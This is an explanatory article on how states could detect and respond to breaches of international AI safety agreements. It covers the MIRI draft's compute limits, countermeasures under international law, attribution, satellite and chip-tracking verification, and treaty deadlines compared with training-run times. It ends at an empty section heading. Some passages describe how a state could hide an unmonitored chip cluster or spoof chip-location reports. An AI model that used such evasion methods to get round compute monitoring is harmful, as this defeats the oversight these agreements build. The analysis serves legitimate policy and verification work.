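# Responding to breaches of AI safety agreements: countermeasures, sanctions, compute denial and sabotage

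## AI safety agreements without an enforcer

An AI safety agreement is a commitment between states to limit or monitor the development or use of artificial intelligence in order to reduce severe risks, such as AI systems escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon. It can be a treaty, which is legally binding, or a political understanding, which is not. No world authority can force a state to comply with either. When one party breaks the agreement, the others must work out for themselves what happened, what they may lawfully do and how far to go. Their options range from diplomatic protest to sabotaging the offending project. In between, they can suspend the agreement, impose economic sanctions or cut off computer chips.

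States have faced this problem before, over nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and trade, and most of the relevant law comes from those fields. AI adds two difficulties. A forbidden training run can finish in days, and the two countries with the most advanced AI, the United States and China, are also among the hardest to coerce.

### What states have agreed so far

As of December 2026 no agreement between states caps how powerful an AI system anyone may build.

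The main treaty on AI is the Framework Convention that the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened for signature in September 2024. China took no part in drafting it. States that ratify the convention must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must report to a conference of the parties on how they do so. But the convention does not cover national defence or most research on unreleased systems, and it allows parties to exempt activities that protect their national security. A secret training run in a military laboratory would probably fall outside it on all of those grounds. Parties must settle disputes over the convention by negotiation or another peaceful means they choose.

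The United States and China have no AI treaty, only a series of talks and announcements. Their officials met about AI in Geneva in May 2024 and discussed it again in September 2026 during trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) described the September talks as the first AI dialogue under that trade mechanism. Xi Jinping then came to Washington for a state visit, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

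The two governments instead published separate announcements. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet issued late on the last night of the visit, announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents. The Chinese State Council published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) carried both wordings, which differ slightly. The American version schedules the next exchange "by" November 2026 and the Chinese version "in" November, and the Chinese text calls the subject AI throughout. "Super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far better than humans at every cognitive task, but the dialogue is not limited to such systems.

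The incident channel is the closest thing the United States and China have to a safety mechanism, but most of its rules are still undecided. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what notice each side would owe the other. The Chinese social-media account 玉渊谭天 found the same gaps in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "What the November US–China AI dialogue will discuss"). It listed what the November talks still had to settle: which events a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what should follow if it fails to report. Until the consequences are settled, a government that didn't report an escaped model would lose some goodwill and perhaps nothing else.

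US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pushed for the channel, gave the most detailed preview of the next step. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he told a New York audience on 10 November that the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It also reports that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he had been reluctant to add new guardrails because of the American lead.

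The Shenzhen meeting took place on 19 November, and its only publicised result on AI concerned weapons. Bessent's account of that result, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contains at least two different rules. One is that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Another is that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved, which would still allow a great deal of small-scale autonomous fighting. Neither side has said how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent's account does not mention a session of the AI dialogue, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece on what the dialogue should take up next, still listed the next round for November.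 Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

It is hard to see how either government could breach any of this in the legal sense. If China suffered a serious incident and did not use the channel, the United States would have a fair complaint, but it could not easily point to a specific duty with a deadline that China had broken. This limits the possible responses, because international law allows a state to set aside its own obligations only in answer to another state's unlawful act.

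### A draft with limits in it

The only AI safety agreements specific enough to break are proposals. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Researchers at MIRI, an American non-profit, expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. They argue that a state could want the same halt for other reasons, such as fear of war, mass unemployment or misuse.

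Their draft works by limiting *compute*, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, supplied mainly by specialised chips in data centres. The ten thousand chips in a company's training cluster are compute, and so is an hour rented on someone else's. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total number of FLOP spent in training measures the size of a training run. Scher and colleagues set two thresholds:

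- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is forbidden.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without asking.

The ban would prohibit training runs as large as those behind some existing models. Scher and colleagues use estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They chose a low ceiling because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because they expect better algorithms to make a run of any given size produce a more capable model each year. The parties could change the thresholds later.

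To check compliance with its limit on training, the draft relies on the chips being expensive, specialised and needed by the thousand. States would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. No one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, and it lets inspectors compare clusters built from different hardware. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might take over some of the monitoring. Because developers could get round a compute limit with better algorithms, the draft also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines the monitoring.

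The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could admit other members, and would try to bring in as many countries as possible. The agreement provides for export controls, sanctions and visa bans in response to violations, a procedure for complaints and, as a last resort, protective actions against a dangerous project.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist. The September announcements suggest that this understates the problem. Washington and Beijing have yet to define an "incident", and the draft agreement would have them admit each other's inspectors to their data centres.

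### Why there is no central enforcer

A domestic regulator can fine or close a company because courts and police enforce its decisions. States have built only a partial version of this enforcement system among themselves.

The United Nations Security Council comes closest to being an enforcer. It can order every member state to apply sanctions, and it can authorise force, but any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto either. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement measures, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. China's position, which a foreign ministry spokesperson repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), is that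 the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Because of the veto, that arrangement would not by itself give anyone power over China or the United States.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if both states have consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts its jurisdiction in general. A treaty could include consent in advance, but if the losing state ignored the judgment, the winner would have to go to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Nicaragua went to the Council in 1986, after the court found that the United States had acted unlawfully by supporting armed rebels against Nicaragua's government. The United States vetoed the resolution calling on it to comply.

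Both institutions face a problem of power that better drafting would not remove. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly every other state, or at least suppress AI development elsewhere. That seems plausible for a medium-sized country that imports its chips. The coalition's power does not help if the violator is the United States or China, because a council of two members cannot form a majority against either.

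The United States has also used up part of its leverage. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese buyers were placing few orders even for the Nvidia H200, the best chip they could still get under licence, because China was trying to build its own supply. A state has less to fear from a threat to withhold something it has already mostly lost. Washington could still offer to restore access as a reward for compliance.

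An AI safety agreement without an enforcer would hold together because each side knows the other is watching and can retaliate or resume the race. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A state that kept honouring an agreement after its rival had abandoned it would be giving up a lead of about that size.

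### The vocabulary of response

Lawyers classify the possible responses to a breach by whether each would be lawful if no breach had occurred. The names of these categories are easy to confuse, partly because journalists call nearly every response a sanction.

*Retorsion* is an unfriendly act that breaks no legal duty, so it needs no legal excuse. For example, a government might refuse visas to a rival's engineers or stop selling the rival AI chips that it had never promised to supply.

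A *countermeasure* is an otherwise unlawful act that the law excuses because it responds to another state's unlawful act and aims to bring that state back into compliance. For example, a state that has promised another a yearly quota of chips by treaty might halt deliveries until the other shuts down a forbidden training run. Countermeasures are lawful only under certain conditions, including proportionality.

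Whether a response counts as retorsion or a countermeasure depends on what the states have promised each other, so an AI agreement could change how a response is classified. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting members with benefits such as access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Once a state has promised that access in a treaty, it can no longer cut it off freely as retorsion and must justify doing so.

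*Reprisal* is the older word for retaliation by otherwise unlawful acts. Lawyers now mostly use it for armed retaliation, such as a missile strike on a data centre to punish its owner for a training run that has already finished. Armed reprisals in peacetime are illegal under the prevailing reading of the UN Charter.

*Sanctions* are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that a state or group of states imposes to change another's conduct, such as a freeze on the bank accounts of a company that runs a forbidden cluster. Calling a measure a sanction does not establish whether it is legal. A sanction may be retorsion, a countermeasure, or a measure that the Security Council has ordered.

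### An invented case: States A and B

To illustrate these distinctions, suppose that State A and State B have a binding treaty with the limits of the MIRI draft. It bans training above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP upwards, and allows no more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. State A sees signs of an undeclared site in State B and estimates that the site holds about 10,000 H100-equivalents and draws about 10 megawatts of electricity.

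The two estimates are consistent. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and servers, networking and cooling bring the total to about a kilowatt per chip. At the 2025 price above, the chips would have cost roughly $310 million.

How much the site matters depends on how fast it could train. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40% of that. Ten thousand of them then deliver about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, which gives these times for a continuous run:

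| Cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents (the most B may keep unmonitored) | about 18 days | about 5 years |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents (the suspected site) | about 42 minutes | about 3 days |

These figures could easily be off by a factor of two, since they depend on the chips and on how well B runs them, but the gap between the rows would remain. The smaller cluster poses almost no threat to the ban, although it could cross the monitored threshold in under three weeks. The suspected site could match DeepSeek-R1's estimated total in about 12 days, and in a month it could reach 10^25 FLOP, ten times the ceiling.

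B may have broken the treaty in more than one way, and A would need to know different things to establish each violation. If the chips are there and no inspectors are, B has exceeded the limit on unmonitored clusters by a factor of about 625, whatever it does with them. If B has also used them to train a model with more than 10^22 FLOP, it needed an approval that it never sought. If the run went past 10^24, B has done what the treaty exists to prevent. So far A has only estimates of chips and power, and it does not know what, if anything, B is training.

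## Establishing that a breach has happened

State A has two estimates and suspects a breach. To hold State B responsible, it must show that a specific act took place at the site, that the treaty forbids it, and that the act was State B's own, not just that of someone inside its borders. Lawyers call this last step *attribution*.

Even if A knew exactly what had happened at the site, A and B could still disagree about whether it broke the treaty. Suppose B trained a model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP and later used another 6 × 10^23 to train it further. Whether B has crossed the 10^24 ceiling depends on whether the treaty counts this as one run or two. Scher and colleagues address this in their draft with a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model. The limit on unmonitored clusters is less open to interpretation, so A should probably base its case on the chips.

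A does not need a court to confirm the breach before it responds, but it acts at its own risk if it is mistaken. A will still want a case that other countries believe, and the practice of the International Court of Justice suggests what proof neutral lawyers would expect. Bosnia and Herzegovina sued Serbia there over genocide in the Bosnian war. According to the court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), charges of such exceptional gravity need "fully conclusive" evidence, both that the acts were committed and that the state was responsible for them. In a thesis on the court's handling of proof, Bills found that it applies a more flexible test of "sufficient" evidence in other kinds of case. An unmonitored chip cluster would probably fall under the flexible test. If A described the same cluster as a threat to human survival, it would invite other countries to demand much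 stronger proof.

### When a company's breach is the state's

Attribution is simple for a government's own ministries, armed forces and laboratories. Their acts count as the state's even when officials exceed their authority or disobey orders. A company's acts, even a state-owned company's, normally count as the state's only if the government instructed the company, directed or controlled the conduct in question, had given the company public powers that it was using at the time, or later adopted the conduct as its own.

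The court reads "control" narrowly. In its 1986 Nicaragua ruling, it did not hold the United States responsible for everything the rebels did. In the Srebrenica case, the government in Belgrade had financed the Bosnian Serb army and paid some of its officers. But the court found no proof that Belgrade had effective control over the particular operations in which the killings took place, and by 13 votes to 2 it cleared Serbia of committing genocide. By the same reasoning, cheap electricity and a government contract would not make a laboratory's secret training run an act of State B. State A would need evidence that B's officials ordered or directed the run.

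The judgment also points to an easier claim, failure to prevent a breach. By 12 votes to 3, the court found that Serbia had broken its separate duty to *prevent* the genocide at Srebrenica. Belgrade had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other government, could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk, and did nothing. The duty required it to use every means reasonably available, even if they might not succeed. How much a state must do under this kind of duty varies. *Due diligence in international law* (Besson, 2023) lists among the factors the state's knowledge of the risk, its capacity to act, its control over the source of the risk and the severity of the possible harm.

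State B would struggle on most of these. A government that has promised to keep AI chips in monitored facilities should notice $310 million worth of them elsewhere. But A can use this argument only if the treaty contains a duty to prevent, as the Genocide Convention does. Proving a failure to prevent may also bring A less than proving that B was behind the breach. Bosnia got a declaration but no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent, because the court could not say that Serbian efforts would have averted the massacre. An AI treaty could go further and make each government responsible for every cluster on its territory, whoever owns it. A would then not have to prove who gave the orders, but B would be responsible even for a smuggler it had honestly tried to catch.

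*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a duty to report violations could help separate guilty governments from careless ones. A host government should normally discover a violation on its territory before foreign inspectors do. If it reports a company for the violation, the company is probably to blame, and if it stays silent, it may be complicit. Silence is fairly weak evidence, though, because the government may have missed the site. A government about to be caught could also report a company as a scapegoat.

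### Where the evidence comes from

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, divide verification of an AI agreement into two jobs. Inspectors must confirm that a state's declared computing is what the state says it is, and that the state has declared all of it. Much of the verification technology helps with the first job, but State A's problem is the second.

The first step is for B to declare its data centres, the chips in them and what the chips are used for. Even a false declaration is useful, because it commits B to claims that other evidence can contradict. Inspectors can then visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that this requires only access, not new technology. But inspectors will find undeclared chips only if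 somebody tells them where to look.

Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track chips than hunt for secret buildings. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow each one from the factory. They could still miss smuggled chips and those that owners held before tracking began. A chip could also report its own location by measuring how quickly it exchanges messages with servers around the world, but anyone who extracts the chip's private key can fake the report.

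Inspectors can check declared computing by re-running part of a training job to see whether they get the same result. They can also compare the power the chips draw with the power the declared work should need, and add up the chip-hours to see whether enough are missing for a secret run. Re-running requires a data centre that both sides trust, and nobody has built one. B might also design code and data to pass the test. Results can differ innocently too, because computers round off numbers and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. None of these checks covers a site that B never declared.

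People who work on a prohibited project might reveal it. OpenAI credited 287 contributors on GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google credited 1,254 on its Gemini models. Any one of them could have talked to an inspector or a foreign intelligence service. But a state planning a violation would use far fewer people, vet them and watch them, and automation keeps reducing the number it needs. For this reason, Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes and interviews unclear. They also note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. These services may be unwilling to show their evidence to others.

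Most of the technical methods for detecting a breach are not ready. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that most of them needed years of research, and that physical access could often substitute for them in the meantime.

### How small a site State A could find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates the size at which each way of finding hidden chips stops working. For satellites it is about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size of A's suspected site. Data centres are recognisable by their cooling equipment, which changes with scale. The last column of the table assumes the same chip performance as the earlier calculation for State B.

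| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers, unusual on so small a building | about 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | about a month |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; everything fits in a 12-metre container | about 10 months |

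The 10 MW figure comes from one test, in which Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a single analysis cannot establish the smallest detectable site, and intelligence agencies may do better. They also assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If somebody is, they say, even a site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

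Electricity records are of limited use in detecting a breach. A utility can see a steady 10 MW load, but the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres of that size (a 70% confidence range, and probably an undercount), and cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and large hospitals can draw similar loads. A state can also avoid the utility by generating power on site. External network traffic reveals little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building.

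There are more than enough untraced chips to supply a site like this. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use Epoch's data, expect that further work could trace many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as powerful as H100s, B's site would need 1% of them. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch's public catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of the total.

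Satellite pictures that show no violation would give A very little evidence that B is keeping to the treaty's limit on training. A careful violator would stay well below 10 MW, and a thousand chips would still exceed the limit in a month. B could also link several small sites. Scher and Thiergart worry that clusters of around 5,000 chips could train a large model together, in which case inspectors would have to watch even fairly small data centres.

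### Working out the odds

Suppose that of 1,000 sites like the one A suspects, 50 hide a forbidden cluster. Before looking at any evidence, A should put the chance of a violation at 5%. Now suppose that a signal, such as heavy cooling equipment in a satellite picture, turns up at 80% of the sites with clusters and 10% of the innocent sites. That is 40 sites with clusters and 95 innocent ones, so a site with the signal has a 40 in 135 chance, or about 30%, of hiding a cluster. Most alarms are false even though the signal is quite good, because there are so many more innocent sites.

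| Independent signals seen | Real clusters remaining | Innocent sites remaining | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| One | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Two | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Three | 25.6 | 0.95 | 96% |

Each signal multiplies the odds of a breach by 8, the ratio of 80% to 10%, so they go from 1:19 to 8:19, 64:19 and 512:19. If A looks for a second signal and does not find it, the chance of a breach drops from 30% to about 9%. The result also depends heavily on the prior, which A has to guess. Two signals raise a prior of 1% to only 39%, while a single signal raises a prior of 20% to 67%.

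The signals in the second and third rows are worth that much only if they are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from another more likely, and they rarely are. A cryptocurrency mine may show both heavy cooling and a steady power draw, so satellite pictures and power records can raise the same false alarm, even though they are separate ways of observing a site and Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as independent. If half of the innocent sites with heavy cooling also show the steady draw, the second signal multiplies the odds by 1.6 instead of 8, and A's estimate ends up at 40%, not 77%. A would do better to look for evidence that a mine would not produce, such as a gap in the chip register or an account from an engineer who has worked at the site.

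Signals can also share a source. Two intelligence agencies may rely on the same informant, or on each other. Somebody who wants the agreement to fail may have planted the evidence.

### Yellow rain and Iraq

Both kinds of mistake have happened in arms control. On 13 September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. The United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying fungal poisons on villagers in Laos and fighters in Cambodia, which would have violated the 1925 Geneva Protocol and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Refugees had described a "yellow rain" that made people ill, and a laboratory in Minnesota had found the toxins on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. In March 1982 the State Department put the deaths in Laos alone at more than 6,000.

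Later findings undermined the case. In 1983 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues noted that the yellow spots were full of pollen and proposed that they were the droppings of wild honeybees, which defecate in mass flights. Meselson and the bee specialist Thomas Seeley experienced such a shower of droppings in Thailand the following year, and Chinese scientists had already described one in 1977. The British government's laboratory at Porton Down found none of the toxins in its samples, and neither did a US Army laboratory that tested dozens. American investigators who went back to the refugees could not confirm the attacks. The US government has never withdrawn the accusation, and a few analysts still defend it.

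Haig had said that the toxins did not occur naturally in the region, but later work found that they did. In effect, the US government had assumed a false-alarm rate of nearly zero without measuring it. State A could make the same mistake if it has never counted how many innocent buildings in B have cooling towers.

The error over Iraq had much worse consequences. On 5 February 2003 US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological-weapons laboratories and a stockpile of 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent, and was still seeking a nuclear bomb. UN inspectors had been back in the country since November. On 7 March the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and said that documents about a uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic. The US-led invasion began on 20 March. The Iraq Survey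 Group, which the invading countries sent to find the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and that it had found no credible indication that Iraq had resumed production. In March 2005 a US presidential commission concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

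Powell had cited four human sources for the mobile laboratories, but the main one, an engineer code-named Curveball, had invented his story, and US military intelligence had marked another as a fabricator nine months before the speech. Analysts also reported growing activity at suspected chemical sites without realising that satellites had begun to photograph those sites more often. If A points more satellites at B's building, it will likewise see more lorries, even if no more are arriving than before.

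Iraq had deceived inspectors in the early 1990s, so it was reasonable to start with a fairly high prior that it was doing so again. But officials could explain every empty warehouse as good concealment, so they made the mistake of hardly lowering their estimate after clean inspections.

### Acting on an ambiguous finding

At 30%, A has good reason to investigate but not to punish. Baker and colleagues set out a series of steps for this situation, each costlier and more confrontational than the last.

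A would begin by asking B to clarify. Arms-control treaties have set up standing commissions of experts to handle such questions. A good answer can settle a misunderstanding with little effort, but some disputes last much longer, as when the United States and Russia argued for years over a missile that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned. The next step is a focused investigation, in which inspectors apply their usual methods more intensively to the suspicious place, with more random samples, interviews and analysts. The IAEA does something similar when it recounts all the material at a nuclear facility. Because these investigations are expensive, every party has a reason to keep its records in order.

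If doubt remains, inspectors could ask for more intrusive checks than the treaty normally allows. A compliance test that usually returns only "yes" or "no" might return more detail. More people might see the declared code and data, starting with the laboratory's own staff and, in the extreme case, including foreign inspectors. Each of these steps increases the risk of leaking secrets. In an emergency, A could demand that B switch off some or all of its clusters as a precaution while the investigation continues. The parties could also impose part of a penalty, or impose the full penalty with some probability. This would deter a state from committing many small violations, each too doubtful to punish on its own.

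Two of these steps fit the invented case badly. A pause covers the clusters that B has declared, but A is worried about an undeclared one, which B says does not exist. The partial penalty may be unlawful, because a countermeasure must respond to an actual breach, and scaling it to a 77% chance of a breach does not meet that requirement. The parties would have to write such penalties into the treaty, or A would have to limit itself to retorsion.

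The whole sequence also takes longer than a three-day training run. It can still establish the violation afterwards, because 10,000 chips are hard to move and their owner will want to keep using them. But this doesn't undo the run, since B can copy the finished model onto a few disks.

The easiest breach for A to prove may be a refused inspection. If the treaty gives A the right to inspect a suspicious site at short notice, B's refusal is itself a breach, and A can prove it without knowing what is in the building. Baker and colleagues say that inspectors could also presume that a refusal indicates a substantive violation, as nuclear inspectors do. A should be careful with that presumption. A government may keep inspectors out to protect an ordinary military secret, so a refusal is much weaker evidence of a forbidden training run than of a breach of the inspection terms.

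## Demanding an explanation, and how long to wait

If State A suspects State B of a breach, the obvious next step is to ask B about it. International law requires A to ask before it responds by withholding something it owes B. This rule is in the articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of lawyers that drafts and codifies international law. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them as a broadly accurate account of the law.

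### The steps before a countermeasure

Under Article 52, A must call on B to meet its obligations, notify B that it has decided to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. The call should be specific. A state that has broken a duty must stop the breach, repair the harm and sometimes promise not to repeat it. A would therefore ask B to halt any training run at the site, bring the chips under monitoring and delete any model it has trained there. B could claim to have deleted a model but secretly keep a copy.

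Article 52 sets no minimum waiting period. It is meant to give B notice of the claim and some chance to answer, and A may send the demand and the notice of countermeasures at the same time. A July 2001 draft of the commission's commentary added that the gap between notice and countermeasures "may be short", but the final version omits those words. A also does not have to wait for the talks to fail. In 1978 a tribunal in an air-traffic dispute between the United States and France declined to forbid countermeasures during negotiations, and the commission based Article 52 on that ruling.

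In urgent cases A may act before it gives notice or offers talks. The commission had in mind a state that empties its accounts in the injured state's banks before anyone can freeze them. In the invented case, suppose a shipment of chips that A promised to B is waiting in one of A's ports. If A announces that it will withhold the chips, B might collect them that afternoon, so A could hold them first and notify B afterwards. The exception covers only what A needs to preserve its rights, such as a temporary freeze, and A must still call on B to stop.

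Article 52 also bars countermeasures once the breach has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both sides. A must then suspend any countermeasures already under way, because it can ask the judges for interim protection instead. If B refuses to cooperate with the court in good faith, A may resume its countermeasures. The Security Council is a political body, so it does not count as a court, and a council of governments like the one in the MIRI draft probably would not count either.

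The bar on countermeasures would seldom protect B. Its training run might end within days, but the breach of the chip limit would continue for as long as the chips stayed outside a monitored facility. Even if B moved them into one, A could still use countermeasures to obtain reparation unless the dispute was before a court, which would require both states' consent.

### Notice before suspending the treaty

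A countermeasure leaves the treaty in force while A withholds some of what it owes. If A wants to suspend the treaty because of B's breach, it must follow a slower procedure in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Article 65 requires A to tell the other parties what it proposes to do and why, and Article 67 requires the notice to be in writing. The other parties then have at least three months to object, "except in cases of special urgency".

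If nobody objects, A may go ahead. B will almost certainly object, and the parties must then look for a peaceful solution. If they have not found one within 12 months of the objection, either side can ask the UN Secretary-General to start non-binding conciliation.

The convention does not define special urgency. A two-day training run looks like a strong example, but urgency would not help A if A were wrong about the breach. In 1992 Hungary gave Czechoslovakia six days' notice that it was ending their treaty on a system of dams on the Danube. The International Court of Justice later found this premature, because Czechoslovakia had not yet diverted the river, which was the breach Hungary relied on. The court also noted that both sides agreed the notice procedure broadly reflects customary law. This matters for an AI agreement because the United States has never ratified the convention.

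A can also wait too long. Under Article 45, a state that knows of a breach but acts as if it accepts that the treaty continues can lose the right to suspend the treaty over that breach. A should therefore put its objection in writing early, even if it keeps the letter private.

### Deadlines in the treaties themselves

A treaty can set its own deadlines. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the part of the Chemical Weapons Convention on suspected violations, gives an accused state 10 days to answer a request for clarification. The complaining state can ask directly or through the convention's Executive Council. It can request a special conference of all the parties if the council route has not settled the matter within 60 days, or sooner if it thinks the matter is urgent.

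The complainant can also skip the questions and request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' warning before inspectors reach its border. The council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours, and neither state takes part in that decision. An annex then gives the accused state up to 108 hours to let the team into the site, so the process can take five days. No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

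Scher and colleagues modelled the dispute procedure in the MIRI draft on the chemical convention's and shortened it. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, a web version of their commentary, says they halved the convention's limit because digital developments can spread quickly, and that five days may still be too long.

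If A is not satisfied with the explanation, it can take the matter to the Executive Council, which can order a challenge inspection. B must then admit the inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. That would make it hard to remove thousands of chips, though B could still send a finished model out over a network. But the 24 hours start only when the council has agreed by consensus, the draft sets no deadline for that decision, and B might be able to block it.

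### How these deadlines compare with a training run

The earlier estimate of about three days for B's site assumed that its chips reach 40% of their top speed, but A should plan its response for a better-run cluster. At 50%, each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so ten thousand chips reach 10^24 FLOP in 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. A thousand chips need 23 days, and the 16 that B may keep unmonitored need four years.

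The next table reverses the calculation. For each deadline, it gives the size of the largest cluster that would have done less than 10^24 FLOP by then, if the run began when the countdown did.

| Step | Time allowed | Largest cluster still below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: host admits inspectors after the council's decision | 24 hours | about 23,000 chips |
| MIRI draft: accused state acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours | about 15,000 |
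| MIRI draft: accused state explains itself | 5 days | about 4,600 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: accused state explains itself | 10 days | about 2,300 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: special conference, if not urgent | 60 days | about 390 |
| Vienna Convention: notice before suspending a treaty | 3 months | about 260 |
| Vienna Convention: conciliation after an objection | 12 months | about 60 |

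Only the two shortest steps end before a run on B's 10,000 chips does, and neither stops the run. An acknowledgement may contain only a denial, and the inspectors' 24 hours begin only after the council has decided. A run on 1,000 chips would last long enough for either treaty's round of questions, but not for the Vienna Convention's three months.

The real margins could be smaller. Scher and colleagues assume that chips train with less precise numbers, which roughly doubles their speed, so that 16 chips need two years instead of four. On that assumption, B's site would finish in about 28 hours, and every figure in the last column would halve. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability has been falling threefold each year. If that continued, a year from now B could match today's 2.3-day run in about 18 hours.

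A response that comes after B has passed the ceiling can still help, because Scher and colleagues set the ceiling below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. B's site would add about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP a day. Its total would be twice the ceiling after five days, roughly equal to DeepSeek-R1's after 10 days, and 39 times the ceiling after three months. So A loses much less by waiting for B's explanation than by waiting out the Vienna Convention's notice period.

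### What A can do while it waits

A can ask B for a precautionary pause, and might get further by offering to pause one of its own clusters for the same few days. It can also take steps that count as retorsion, such as refusing to license chips it never promised. These measures require neither notice nor proof of a breach, so they are safer than an urgent countermeasure while A still puts the chance of a breach at around 30%.

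If the treaty gives a court jurisdiction, A can ask it for an emergency order, which can come quickly. In March 1999 Germany asked the International Court of Justice to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, and the court ordered a stay within a day. Arizona executed him on the day of the order. The court ruled in 2001 that its emergency orders are binding, but it cannot enforce them.

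### Asking quietly or accusing in public

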